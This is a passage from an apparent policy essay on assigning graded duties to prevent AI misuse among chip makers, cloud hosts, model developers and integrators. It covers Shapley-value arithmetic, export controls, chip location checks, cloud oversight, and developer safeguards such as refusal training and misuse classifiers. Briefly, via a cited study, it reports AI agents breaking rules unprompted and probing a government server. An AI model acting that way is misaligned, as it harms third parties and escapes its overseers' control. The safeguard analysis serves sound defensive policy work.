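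The rule need not assign the duty to the wrongdoer, who may be anonymous or unable to pay. For example, in *Holding Internet Service Providers Accountable*, Lichtman and Posner (2004) questioned why internet providers were largely immune from liability for the worms and viruses that spread through their networks.

A graded duty differs from the least-cost avoider rule mainly because it binds several companies at once. Suppose that misuse of an AI service would cause $10 million of harm a year if nobody prevented it. The developer can run a filter that stops 60 per cent of attempts, and the integrator can run one that stops 40 per cent of those that reach it. Each filter costs $1 million a year. The developer is the least-cost avoider because its filter prevents more harm for the same money, $6 million a year. Adding the integrator's filter would prevent 40 per cent of the remaining $4 million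 of harm, or $1.6 million, for another $1 million. A rule that made only the developer responsible could miss this gain, while a graded duty would require both companies to act.

A defender of Calabresi could reply that the developer would hire the integrator to run the second filter if it had to pay for all the remaining harm. That may happen between two firms with a contract, but a chip maker three steps away has no contract with the integrator and may not know it exists. However, a graded duty without a cost limit could require safeguards that cost more than the harm they prevent, which the economists' approach is designed to avoid.

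### Four safeguards in a row

The numbers in this example are invented, and real ones would be hard to get. Four companies have independent safeguards against the same kind of misuse. The chip maker's safeguards stop 1 per cent of the attempts that reach them, the cloud host's stop 10 per cent, the developer's 60 per cent and the integrator's 40 per cent. The share of attempts that gets past all four is 0.99 × 0.90 × 0.40 × 0.60, or 21.4 per cent, so together the companies stop 78.6 per cent.

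One measure of a company's influence is its marginal effect, which is how much more misuse would succeed if that company alone removed its safeguards. Without the developer's safeguards, 53.5 per cent of attempts would succeed instead of 21.4 per cent, so the developer's marginal effect is 32.1 percentage points.

The four marginal effects add up to only 48.9 points, although the companies stop 78.6 per cent of attempts. The developer and the integrator could each have stopped many of the same attempts, so those attempts count towards neither company's marginal effect. Adding up what each company would stop on its own counts those attempts twice and gives 111 per cent.

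The Shapley value divides the whole 78.6 points among the companies. It assumes that they add their safeguards one after another, and each gets credit for the additional attempts it stops when it joins. If the developer joins first, it gets 60 points. If it joins second, after the integrator, only 60 per cent of attempts are still getting through, so it gets 36. If it joins last, it gets 32.1. The four companies can join in 24 orders, and a company's Shapley value is its average credit across all of them.

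| Company | Stops on its own (%) | Marginal effect (points) | Shapley value (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Cloud host | 10 | 2.4 | 5.8 |
| Developer | 60 | 32.1 | 45.6 |
| Integrator | 40 | 14.3 | 26.7 |
| Total, before rounding | 111 | 48.9 | 78.6 |

According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value* entry, Shapley derived the formula from a few conditions. The shares must add up to the total, and a member who contributes nothing must get nothing. Two members who contribute identically must get equal shares. If two problems are combined, each member's share must be the sum of its shares in the two.

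A regulator deciding whether to require one more safeguard should look at its marginal effect. If misuse would do $10 million of harm, the chip maker's safeguards prevent about $22,000 of it once the other three companies have acted, so they are worth having only if they cost less than that. The Shapley value is more useful for dividing a shared bill, such as the cost of a joint reporting centre.

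Marginal effects can mislead a regulator who is considering several changes at once. Removing both the developer's and the integrator's safeguards would let through another 67.7 per cent of attempts, far more than the 46.3 per cent obtained by adding their separate marginal effects.

### Why the shares change

If the user downloads an open-weight model and runs it on rented machines, no developer or integrator safeguards are in place. The chip maker and the cloud host together stop 10.9 per cent of attempts. The host's Shapley value is 9.95 percentage points and the chip maker's is 0.95. The host's share of the misuse prevented rises from about 7 per cent to 91 per cent, although the host has changed nothing. If the user ran the model on a private machine instead, the host's share would be zero.

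A company's influence also depends on the type of misuse. An integrator that knows its customers may be good at spotting fraud but poor at recognising a dangerous question about viruses. A law that set one percentage for each type of company would therefore be wrong for much of the misuse it covered. It would be better for the law to set the method for measuring influence and let the regulator apply it to each type of misuse separately.

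The example also assumes that the safeguards fail independently, which is optimistic. An integrator may buy its filter from the developer, or a trick that gets past one filter may also get past the other. In the worst case, the integrator's filter catches only attempts that the developer's would have caught anyway. The four companies then stop 64.4 per cent of attempts instead of 78.6, and a regulator who multiplied their failure rates would overestimate the public's safety.

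In that case the integrator's marginal effect is zero, but its Shapley value is still 19.3 points, because its filter would matter if the developer's were missing. Ferey and Dehez (2016), in *Overdetermined Causation Cases, Contribution and the Shapley Value*, explain this difference with a standard legal example. Two campers carelessly leave fires burning, and the fires merge and destroy a lodge that either would have destroyed alone. Neither fire was necessary, but that doesn't mean neither contributed. For prevention, the 19.3 points are best understood as the value of having the integrator's filter as a backup. Whether that backup is worth paying for depends on how likely the developer's filter is to fail.

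Safeguards at two competing cloud hosts combine differently, since neither host's check prevents anything unless the other host checks too. *Causation and the Incentives of Multiple Injurers* (Lando and Schweizer, 2021) analyses such cases under a rule that makes a careless company pay only for harm that its own care would have prevented. If both hosts are careless, neither pays, because the criminal would have used the other, so neither has a reason to start checking. The rule also allows a good outcome in which both check, because a host that was the only careless one would have to pay for all the harm. Making each careless host pay its Shapley value, here half of the harm, gives both a reason to check whatever the other does, provided that a check costs less than that half. This is the Court's argument from combined efforts, expressed in terms of money. The model assumes that companies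 act at the same time, but a real host might wait to see what its rival does.

### A share of the effect is not a share of blame

The developer has the largest Shapley value in the example because it has the best safeguards. Reading its 45.6 points as blame would condemn the company that prevented the most misuse. *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) warns that under the Shapley value, those who contribute more to a task may get more of the blame, against most people's intuitions. It adds that definitions of moral responsibility generally include intention and knowledge as well as causation, and the person who misuses an AI system usually has far more of both than any of the companies.

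When American courts divide damages in accident cases, they first determine which harm each defendant caused and then how responsible each was for it. Ferey and Dehez (2016) show in *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value* that a weighted version of the Shapley value reproduces both steps. The weights can represent each defendant's responsibility, but somebody still has to judge that responsibility and choose the weights.

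For AI agents, *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (2026) proposes calculating how much each component contributed to a harmful event and tracing the component to the company behind it. Each party would get a score between 0 and 1 for each event and each aspect of responsibility. The weights given to these aspects would be recorded, so others could at least see and dispute them. But these scores measure responsibility for harm that has already happened, while a duty to prevent misuse applies beforehand and can be large even for a company that has done nothing wrong.

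### The reward for giving influence up

If a company's duty rises with its present influence, the company has a reason to reduce that influence. In the worked example, the developer could do so by removing its filter. Its influence would fall from 60 per cent to nothing, and its duty would fall too. The share of attempts stopped would drop from 78.6 to 46.5 per cent, and the integrator's marginal effect would rise from 14.3 to 35.6 percentage points. A regulator who then recalculated duties would shift work from the developer, which created the problem, to the integrator, its customer.

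Something like this happened in American libel law. Perry and Zarsky describe a traditional scheme in which publishers such as newspapers, which control what they print, face strict liability, while those with less control over the content are liable only if they know it is defamatory. They argue that the scheme skewed incentives when people began to post anonymously online. In 1991 a federal court treated CompuServe, an online service that did not review what appeared on it, as a distributor. In 1995 a New York court treated its rival Prodigy as a publisher because it screened posts for offensive language. Screening therefore exposed Prodigy to stricter liability than CompuServe faced. Congress reversed that result in 1996 by giving online services broad immunity, which removed the penalty for screening but also most of the legal pressure to prevent harm.

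Engineers may think of influence narrowly even without a legal incentive. Cen and colleagues cite interviews by Widder and Nafus (2023), which suggest that people who build AI from modules accept responsibility only for the parts they directly control. *Law at the Speed of AI* makes a similar division a legal principle, under which whoever controls a layer of a system can be held liable if that layer fails. This is fair to companies that never had control, but if a company designs its system so that it no longer controls a layer, there can be nobody except the wrongdoer to hold liable for that layer.

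A regulator could instead count the influence that a company could have kept or built at reasonable cost. Negligence law already makes a similar comparison. Lando and Schweizer give the example of a driver who hits a pedestrian at 57 miles per hour where the limit is 50. The court asks what would have happened if the driver had been going 50, not if the driver had stayed at home. The regulator could likewise compare the developer that removed its filter with a careful developer in the same business. The first developer's influence would still count as 60 per cent, so it would gain nothing by removing the filter.

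Influence is easiest to measure when a company visibly gives some up, for instance by deleting its logs or switching off a filter, because the decision has a date and usually a record of the reasons. It is harder to tell which safeguards a company could have built but never did. A regulator can look at competitors, since a check that one cloud host can afford is probably affordable for another of the same size. But if the whole industry avoids looking for misuse, no company will stand out, much as large opioid orders stopped standing out when doctors everywhere prescribed more. The regulator would then need evidence from outside the industry, such as its own trials of a new safeguard.

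Companies also have good reasons to give up influence. A hospital may want a model that runs on its own computers so that no outsider sees patients' records, and a messaging service may encrypt conversations to protect its users from thieves. If the law treated every such design as evasion, it would push companies to monitor everybody. The "reasonable cost" of keeping influence therefore has to include what lawful users would lose as well as what the company would spend. A developer could then defend a private design by showing who benefits from it, unless the main benefit is that the developer knows less.

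A developer's influence over an open-weight model mostly ends at release, so the assessment has to come before then. Measuring influence only at the time of a crime would leave out the influence the developer had when it decided to release the model.

Even a well-designed measure of influence will not prevent every change in companies' behaviour. *The economics of platform liability* (Lefouili and Madio, 2022) points out that stricter liability can affect a platform's prices, terms, investments and business model, partly in ways that lawmakers did not intend. A company might leave a risky market, which would reduce misuse only if its customers did not move to a less careful supplier.

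### Dividing prevention by control

*Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026) allocates duties in a similar way, though for incidents in which AI agents broke rules without being told to, not for misuse. It takes from criminology the idea of giving preventive duties to whoever controls the offender, the target or the setting, and applies it to developers, the partners and deployers who run tests or services, the operators of individual agents, platforms such as software registries, and the AI system itself. It gives developers primary responsibility for five of eight types of incident and gives the AI system none, because the system controls none of the conditions that produced its conduct.

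Lemieux and Abouzeid allocate duties according to each party's capacity for control, along with its foreseeable exposure, resources and institutional role. They state that this allocation is not a finding of blame or legal liability, and that control is a reason to consider giving a party a duty but does not prove that the party has one.

Their table also lists what each party could have used but did not. One failure listed for developers is a monitor that covered only 20 per cent of samples. Under a measure of present influence, that gap would count as a limit on what the developer could do. Lemieux and Abouzeid treat it as something the developer should have fixed, which amounts to counting influence that a company could have built.

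Lemieux and Abouzeid depart from the least-cost avoider rule. In three sequences of events, the cheapest places to intervene were, respectively, a registry's list of blocked email domains, a code-sharing site's identity checks, and a poorly protected Australian government agency server that the agents had probed. A strict reading of the rule might make the agency pay for the attack on itself. Lemieux and Abouzeid conclude only that a cheap fix existed, and that any duty to make it would depend on proportionality, resources and a separate legal basis.

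The allocation uses words such as "primary", "shared" and "secondary" instead of percentages. That is probably the right level of precision for a first attempt at a graded duty, given how uncertain the inputs are. But a company cannot tell from these words how much to spend, and the table has no row for chip makers.

### Finding the companies

All of these measures require knowing which companies were involved. The records are poor, as Allmendinger and colleagues found when they compared AI incidents with the risks that companies disclose to American investors. Of their 9,001 incidents, 3,828 (43 per cent) were classed under malicious actors and misuse. In 1,706 of those, the researchers could not name any organisation that had provided or deployed the AI system. News reports about fake videos often describe the victim but not the tool used to make the video.

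Only 1,901 incidents could be compared with company filings, and misuse made up 8 per cent of them. A regulator who studied only incidents traceable to a listed company would therefore greatly underestimate how common misuse is.

Upstream companies are even harder to find. The main analysis covered the company that provided the finished system and the one that deployed it. Including suppliers of components, such as the model inside another firm's product, added only 53 incidents, six of them through NVIDIA. NVIDIA designs most of the chips that AI runs on, so that low number must reflect what journalists mention more than what the systems used. The count also leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic, which did not file with the American securities regulator. Yet OpenAI was linked to more incidents than any listed company except Alphabet, Google's owner.

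Better incident records would help to identify the companies, but they could not supply the percentages in the worked example because they include only attempts that succeeded and were discovered. To learn that a filter stops 60 per cent of attempts, a regulator also needs to know how many it stopped, and usually only the company has that number. The regulator could produce its own figures by posing as a customer and counting how many staged attempts each company catches. The European Commission did something similar when it had goods bought from Temu and tested. Staged attempts would not show how many real criminals go to another supplier after a refusal, so the regulator would have to estimate that separately.

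## What chip makers and cloud hosts can see and stop

Chip makers and cloud hosts supply the computing power behind most AI systems, but they know little about the requests users send. Chip makers have most of their influence before they ship a chip, while cloud hosts keep theirs for as long as a customer rents their machines.

### What a chip maker knows about its buyers

A chip maker knows most of its direct customers, but many chips then pass through distributors and resellers, and the maker may see only the first sale. By the third sale, the seller may be a trading company that was unknown a year earlier.

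A chip maker can learn more about an order by asking the buyer. Warning signs include a buyer with no history in computing, a delivery address that belongs to a freight company, and an order too large for the building it is going to. Suppose a reseller orders 10,000 processors for a data centre abroad. Each processor and its share of the server draw roughly a kilowatt, so the site needs about 10 megawatts, plus power for cooling. If the local power connection supplies only 2 megawatts, most of the processors are probably going somewhere else. The maker can check this before shipping, without looking at anybody's data.

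Chip makers usually can't see what their chips are doing once they are running. NVIDIA offers customers software for monitoring large numbers of its chips, but a customer planning a crime has no reason to install it. The maker generally can't switch a chip off remotely, but it can refuse updates, repairs and future orders. Such a refusal can hurt a company that buys new chips every year, but it hardly affects a criminal who needs only one machine.

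### Export licences

Governments have so far used chip makers' influence mainly through export controls. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security grants licences to send a particular product to a particular buyer or destination, and it can refuse a licence or attach conditions. Its rules also cover many chips made abroad with American technology, including processors that TSMC makes in Taiwan.

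The Bureau has restricted, but not completely banned, sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Nash (2026) reports in *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties* that the Trump administration approved huge chip sales to Chinese companies. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have extended licensing worldwide, but the Trump administration never enforced it.

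The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule and set new controls. This interim final rule took effect on 19 November 2026, but the Bureau is accepting comments until 19 January 2027. Sellers now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the Bureau sees a higher than normal risk that the chips will be diverted to buyers who could not lawfully obtain them. Sellers need no licence for buyers with an American headquarters or parent company if they report the transaction. Chip exporters, foreign chip factories and data centres must also perform "robust due diligence" on their customers, including checking who owns or controls them.

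A factory that makes chips for other companies must presume that any advanced processor ordered by a designer without official approval is for a data centre and falls under the strictest controls. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the November rule leaves factories fewer ways to rebut this presumption, depending on where the designer or its parent company has its headquarters. A factory therefore gains nothing by not asking what a chip is for. A graded duty could apply a similar presumption to AI companies that prefer not to know how their systems are used.

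Export controls are a rough tool against misuse because they sort buyers mainly by country. A Malaysian university that wants advanced chips for medical research now has to wait for a licence, while a fraudster in Ohio can rent an hour on the same kind of chip without one. Curl and Rozenshtein argue more generally that interventions become blunter the further upstream they are.

### How smugglers get chips

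Smugglers exploit how little a chip maker sees after the first sale. In December 2025, US prosecutors described a scheme to send at least $160 million worth of NVIDIA's H100 and H200 processors to China and elsewhere, using paperwork that misstated the shipments' contents and destinations. In a related case, people at American warehouses replaced NVIDIA's labels with those of an invented company.

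$160 million buys a little over 5,000 processors at about $30,000 each. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) estimates that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips reached China illegally in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The range is too wide to show whether enforcement is working, but it suggests prosecutors find only a small part of the trade.

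Evidence from late 2026 is weaker. Nash reports that federal investigators are examining whether anyone illegally rerouted chips, and that the Commerce Department has restricted seven Asian firms. The investigation may find nothing. The Bureau's list of five risky countries shows where officials expect diversion but doesn't count missing chips.

Smuggling on this scale matters most for misuse that needs a lot of computing power, such as a hostile government's effort to train a model for cyberattacks. Stopping all of it would make almost no difference to someone who wants to write scam messages, because they can rent a machine, use an ordinary chatbot or run a small open-weight model on a gaming computer.

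### Chips that report where they are

A chip maker would regain some of the influence it loses at the sale if a chip's location could be verified. The Chip Security Act, which members of Congress introduced in May 2025, would require a way to check the location of advanced chips. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists three methods in the draft: building inspections, company statements, and location signals (pings) from the chips.

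A simple ping system measures how long a message takes to travel from a trusted server to the chip and back. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. Beijing is about 4,500 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip in Beijing cannot answer a server in Singapore in less than 30 milliseconds. A smuggler can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but cannot make it seem nearer. The chip also has to sign its reply with a secret key stored inside it, because otherwise the smuggler could have another machine in Singapore answer in its place.

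The method is better at telling countries apart than buildings, and it doesn't show what the chip is doing. A missing reply is hard to interpret because the chip may be on its way to a smuggler or in a hospital that keeps its machines off the internet.

Other proposals go further than location. *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* (Kulp, Gonzales and colleagues, 2024), a paper for the research organisation RAND, examined chips that would do a set amount of computing and then stop until their owner obtained a new digital licence, which a smuggler could not get. The paper also considered chips that exchange data at high speed only with a preset group of other chips. This would prevent a buyer from combining small batches from many sellers into a machine large enough to train an advanced model. Neither mechanism would stop someone from running a small model for fraud on chips they had bought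 lawfully.

Chip makers object that such features would make their products less secure. In August 2025 NVIDIA's chief security officer, David Reber, argued that remote off switches and hidden means of access would help hackers. An attacker who obtained the key to an off switch might be able to use it against every hospital, bank and power company that used the chip. NVIDIA also worries that foreign buyers would stop trusting American products. China's internet regulator had summoned the company that July to explain alleged security risks in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market.

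The security objection is strong against an off switch but weaker against location checks. A chip can answer a ping without accepting an order to stop, so a smuggler with a stolen key could fake a location but could not shut down a hospital. Signing keys and the software around them still need protection, and errors could cause trouble for innocent owners. Foreign buyers may also distrust any chip that reports to an American company, whatever it reports. A trial in which willing customers use the system and outside researchers attack it would show how serious these problems are.

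The feasibility of the checks is also in dispute. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But according to Newsroom America, Bill Foster, a Democratic member of Congress who co-sponsors the bill, told MIT Technology Review that NVIDIA's representatives had privately said they could do it. They put nothing in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm his account.

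If Foster is right, a regulator could count location data as influence that NVIDIA could have built at reasonable cost.

### The chip bills in Congress

Congress had not passed the Chip Security Act by 3 December 2026. Its supporters hope to attach it to the annual defence bill, which the President would find harder to veto. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) describes an attempt in July to put three China-focused export measures into that bill. By mid-October the full House of Representatives and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the bill, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026).

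Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026) reports that lawmakers were pressing for at least four bills on chip exports in November, after a spying scandal involving NVIDIA's chief executive. One of them, the AI Overwatch Act, would give Congress more power over exports of advanced chips. Congress is also considering limits on China's access to chipmaking equipment. In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), Brendan Steinhauser, who runs an advocacy group for AI safety, guesses that there is up to a 65 per cent chance that at least a couple of the measures will pass. The scandal that increased support for the bills had little to do with whether location checks work.

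### What duty would fit a chip maker

A chip maker has almost no influence over fraud, blackmail or fake intimate images, because it can neither notice nor stop them. It has much more influence over a large, organised effort to train a dangerous model. Such an effort needs thousands of advanced chips, the order may look suspicious, and few other companies can fill it.

A graded duty should concentrate on large orders. A dominant chip maker could be required to check whether each large buyer has a plausible use for the chips and a building that can run them. It could also keep records of serial numbers, require resellers to name the final buyer, and stop supplying resellers whose chips turn up in the wrong hands. These steps cost little compared with the price of the chips. At a minimum, a small chip maker would have to make the same checks on large orders, but it would have fewer such orders.

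Chip makers, like opioid distributors, earn money on every order, so a regulator should test their checks on buyers, for instance by posing as a dubious reseller.

Location checks would be a reasonable further duty for chips going to places with a record of diversion, if trials show that the checks are secure. A remote off switch is harder to justify because it would expose many lawful users to a new danger and would help only if the maker learned of misuse that it normally cannot see.

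### What a cloud host's records reveal

A cloud host knows much more about its customers than a chip maker does, because it has a continuing relationship with them. When somebody opens an account, the host usually gets a name, an email address and payment details. It can see where the customer logs in from, which kinds of machine they rent, how many and for how long, and how much data goes in and out.

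Customer identity records can mislead because criminals pay with stolen cards, set up front companies or break into honest customers' accounts. After a break-in, the records still correctly identify the victim, so a sudden change in use, such as a small shop renting hundreds of AI chips overnight, is a better clue than the name on the account.

The content of a customer's work is harder for a host to see. Customers can encrypt stored files and the messages between machines, and some newer processors can also keep the host from reading data while a program is using it. The host may also have agreed by contract not to look at customers' data. Many hospitals, law firms and banks could not rent machines without these protections. A host that sells access to AI models through its own interface may see more, but it is then doing part of a model developer's or integrator's work.

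A host can see some signs of crime without reading a customer's files. If a rented machine tries to connect to thousands of strangers' computers in a few minutes, the customer may be looking for a way to break in. Victims can often trace an attack to the host's network and complain. A host that acts on such complaints may stop a cyberattack within minutes, whether or not the attacker used AI.

### A training run and a single query

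Training a large model is much easier for a cloud host to notice than a single harmful request to one. If a developer rents 16,000 processors for 80 days, it uses about 31 million processor-hours, which would cost about $61 million at $2 an hour. If a model uses eight processors for ten seconds to answer a request for a scam message, it uses about 0.02 processor-hours. The training run takes more than a billion times as much computing, so the host would notice it.

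A training run also has a recognisable pattern. Thousands of processors work close to full capacity, day and night, and exchange results with one another. A service that answers users' questions usually gets busier and quieter with the time of day, and more of its traffic goes to the outside world. A host can measure processor use and network traffic without opening the customer's files.

Hosts can't always tell training from ordinary service. Some training methods have a model write huge numbers of answers and then learn from the best of them, so part of the run looks like ordinary service. A customer can also split work among several hosts, or adjust an open-weight model for a criminal purpose. That adjustment may take a few machines and a few hours, so the customer looks to the host like a student or a small start-up.

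A host also cannot infer a developer's intent from the size of a run. The developer in the example may be building a tool for drug research, but a host that sees only processor-hours has no way to know that. The host has reason to ask questions about a large run, but should not refuse service because of size alone.

### Four jobs for cloud hosts

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that cloud hosts help governments oversee the most computing-intensive AI work in four ways. As securers, they would protect valuable models and machines from theft. As record keepers, they would record who used large amounts of computing and give this information to the authorities where the law required. As verifiers, they would check customers' statements about their work, for example by comparing a declared training run with the computing used. As enforcers, they would limit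 or end service to customers who broke the rules.

The proposal suits hosts because they already guard buildings, keep billing records and close accounts, and the record keeping requires little information they don't already collect. But it was mainly a plan for overseeing powerful models, and it does much less about a criminal who uses somebody else's model. A host can more easily verify how much computing a customer used than what the customer used it for.

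The US government tried to make part of this compulsory. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required American cloud hosts and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of foreign customers, and to report foreigners who trained large AI models that could help with malicious cyber activity. The identity checks were based on an order President Trump signed in January 2021. The reports on training were based on an October 2023 presidential order, which Trump revoked when he returned to office in January 2025. The Department appears never to have issued a final rule.

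In June 2026 two members of Congress introduced a milder measure, the Cloud Security Act. It would let hosts voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). One sponsor, Josh Gottheimer, said companies needed legal clarity before they could report. Because reporting would be voluntary, the bill would help hosts that want to report but are held back by confidentiality promises, and would not affect hosts that would rather keep the customer. The bill does not appear to have become law.

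### The new rule on remote access

For years, a Chinese company that could not lawfully buy an advanced American chip could still rent time on one in another country through a cloud host. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this gap to an official opinion of January 2009 that providing computing capacity over a network was not subject to export controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security reaffirmed that position in 2014.

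The rule of November 2026 narrows the gap. Anyone who sends advanced chips to a data centre abroad, or transfers them within a foreign country, now needs a licence if they know the data centre will provide a significant volume of computing to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. If a data centre begins serving such customers after receiving the chips, its owner or operator must get a licence then. Data centres that were already serving them have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to get one. The Bureau decides applications case by case, and it exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies.

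"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's total processing performance is its peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. NVIDIA's H100 can do about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, or roughly 15,800 units, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s. Meta used up to 16,000 H100s to train its largest Llama 3.1 model in 2024. The threshold therefore exempts small customers but covers projects far smaller than Meta's.

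A fixed threshold gives companies a reason to stay just below it. The rule adds together data centres that work as a single system, so an operator cannot avoid it by putting 500 chips in each of two connected buildings. But Morrison Foerster suggest that operators with several sites consider whether to keep computing for customers from China and the other listed countries separate. A customer could also rent 700 chips from each of three unrelated hosts. Each host would see only a permitted amount, and the hosts could discover the total only by comparing their records.

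The licence requirement depends on what the companies know, much as a State's duty to prevent genocide depends on what the State knows. In American export law, knowledge includes awareness that something is highly probable, and officials can infer that awareness when somebody deliberately avoids the facts. The Court's test is somewhat broader, because it also covers a State that should have known of the risk but was only careless. The Bureau narrows this difference by requiring companies to carry out due diligence on their customers.

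The rule also gives a careless foreign host that needs American chips a reason to check its customers. This works only while the host has no good alternative supplier, and it has less effect on the use of chips that the host already owns and never needs to replace.

The rule seems mostly not to cover data centres inside the United States, since renting out a chip that stays there doesn't export it. The Remote Access Security Act would also let the government control foreigners' remote access to chips. The House passed it in January 2026, but it appears not to have become law.

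Even if fully applied, these measures would address only part of AI misuse. The Bureau's reasons for the rule include weapons of mass destruction, cyber-espionage and disinformation, all of which can involve misuse. But because the rule selects customers by the location of their headquarters, it requires a licence for a large Chinese company even if its plans are harmless, and doesn't cover an American company that plans to commit crimes.

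### Privacy and competition

Civil liberties groups have reason to worry about hosts that watch their customers. Even records that leave out the content of customers' work can reveal secrets, such as which start-up is about to launch a model or which newspaper is analysing a large leak. Once hosts keep such records for one purpose, governments may request them for other purposes.

A duty can limit this danger by relying on the records hosts already keep for billing. Hosts would look more closely only at very large customers or after a specific complaint, and would give information to the authorities only under rules set by a legislature. Some risk remains, because even a short list of the largest customers is valuable to spies and rivals. Requiring hosts to break their customers' encryption would be much worse, because it would weaken protection for everybody, while a careful criminal could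 move to a private machine.

Amazon, Microsoft and Google also compete with some of the AI companies that rent their machines. If a host must question customers about large training runs, it may learn a rival's plans or find a pretext to delay the rival's work. A separate compliance team, a ban on using the answers for commercial purposes and an outside body to hear complaints would reduce this risk. For the most sensitive questions, the customer could give its answers to a regulator and only a certificate to the host.

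Checks also cost small hosts proportionally more than large ones, as they do with banks. A threshold based on how much computing a customer rents would help, because a host with no very large customers would have few detailed checks to make. But exempting small hosts entirely would attract criminals to them. Curl and Rozenshtein note a related tension in AI policy: measures that spread power among more companies may make enforcement harder. An identity service that several small hosts share and pay for together would reduce the conflict but not remove it.

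### What duty would fit a cloud host

A host has most influence over large training runs, cyberattacks launched from its machines, and customers who have already drawn complaints. It has some influence over people who rent a machine to run an open-weight model. It may be the only company left that can stop them, but it will seldom recognise what they are doing. It has very little influence over harmful requests sent through another company's chatbot.

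Closing an account is quick but can hurt many innocent people. If an integrator has 50,000 users and five are fraudsters, cutting off the integrator removes nearly 10,000 lawful users for each fraudster. The host should normally pass a complaint to the integrator and give it a short time to act. If the integrator does nothing, the host can restrict part of the service before ending all of it, much as Microsoft withdrew only some services from an Israeli military customer in 2025. During an attack, the host may have to disconnect the machine at once and explain afterwards.

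As a minimum duty, every host could verify each customer's payment method, keep basic records, provide an address for complaints and answer them promptly. Before renting out hundreds of advanced chips, a host could also establish who owns the customer and ask what the chips are for. The largest hosts could have further duties, such as employing staff to look for hijacked accounts and securely comparing warnings with other hosts, so that an expelled attacker cannot simply open an account elsewhere.

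A host should have to make these checks, but not to read customers' files or guarantee that no customer is a criminal. This would be an obligation of conduct, so a host that made the checks and still missed a fraudster among its small customers would have met it, while a host that left a machine running after 20 well-founded complaints about it would have failed to meet it.

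## What model developers and integrators can see and stop

A model developer that sells access to its model can read what users ask and what the model answers, while a cloud host can measure how heavily its machines are used. An integrator usually knows less about the model than the developer does, but more about the person using it.

### What a developer that sells access can see

A developer has much the same account records on users of its own chatbot as a cloud host has on its customers. It can also ask for proof of identity. Business Today (2026) reported in April that Anthropic had begun asking for a government identity document and a live selfie in a small number of cases where a user's activity suggested fraud or abuse.

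The developer knows far less about people who reach its model through an integrator's account, and may be unable to tell whether 1,000 requests came from 1,000 people or from one. Some of the requests may not come from the integrator's users. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*, requests made with a stolen access key look ordinary individually, so a developer has to watch for unusual behaviour over a longer period.

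Even a developer that reads every word of a request may not learn its purpose. Companies hire security testers to break into their own networks, and the testers need much the same help as criminals. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four classes, from prohibited uses such as ransomware to benign ones such as repairing known flaws. It puts security testing in a high-risk class, where legitimate requests differ from harmful ones in who is doing the work and who authorised it, and the developer can seldom reliably determine either.

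### Refusals, classifiers and bans

A developer's safeguards start with refusal training, which rewards the model for declining harmful requests and answering harmless ones, so that the finished model refuses on its own. Refusals can also depend on the user. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, to refuse a broader range of requests from people the company has flagged as potentially high risk, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026).

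Classifiers are separate AI systems that monitor a conversation as it happens and can block a request or an answer. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a design with two stages. The first stage screens every conversation by checking the model's internal calculations, which takes very little compute. Only suspicious conversations go on to the second stage, a slower, more accurate classifier that reads the answer together with the request. The first stage can raise many false alarms without disrupting users because it doesn't block anything by itself.

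Developers also monitor accounts for misuse that the classifiers missed. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that Anthropic uses. After each answer, the system automatically prompts the model to assess the conversation. The assessment covers whether the request may be harmful, the kind of harm, whether the model refused, and how urgently a person should review the conversation. This takes little extra computation because the model has already processed the conversation. The company can then warn the user, or suspend or ban the account.

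Developers have begun to verify users before giving them access to capabilities that are useful but too dangerous to offer to everybody. This lets developers learn who is asking, which they cannot reliably tell from the text of a request. Anthropic sells one underlying model under two names (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Anyone can use Fable, which has strict safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that do defensive security work or biomedical research can apply for access to Mythos, where those safeguards are looser. OpenAI planned to open Astra's most advanced cybersecurity capabilities first to a group of testers, and then to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

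### How well the safeguards work

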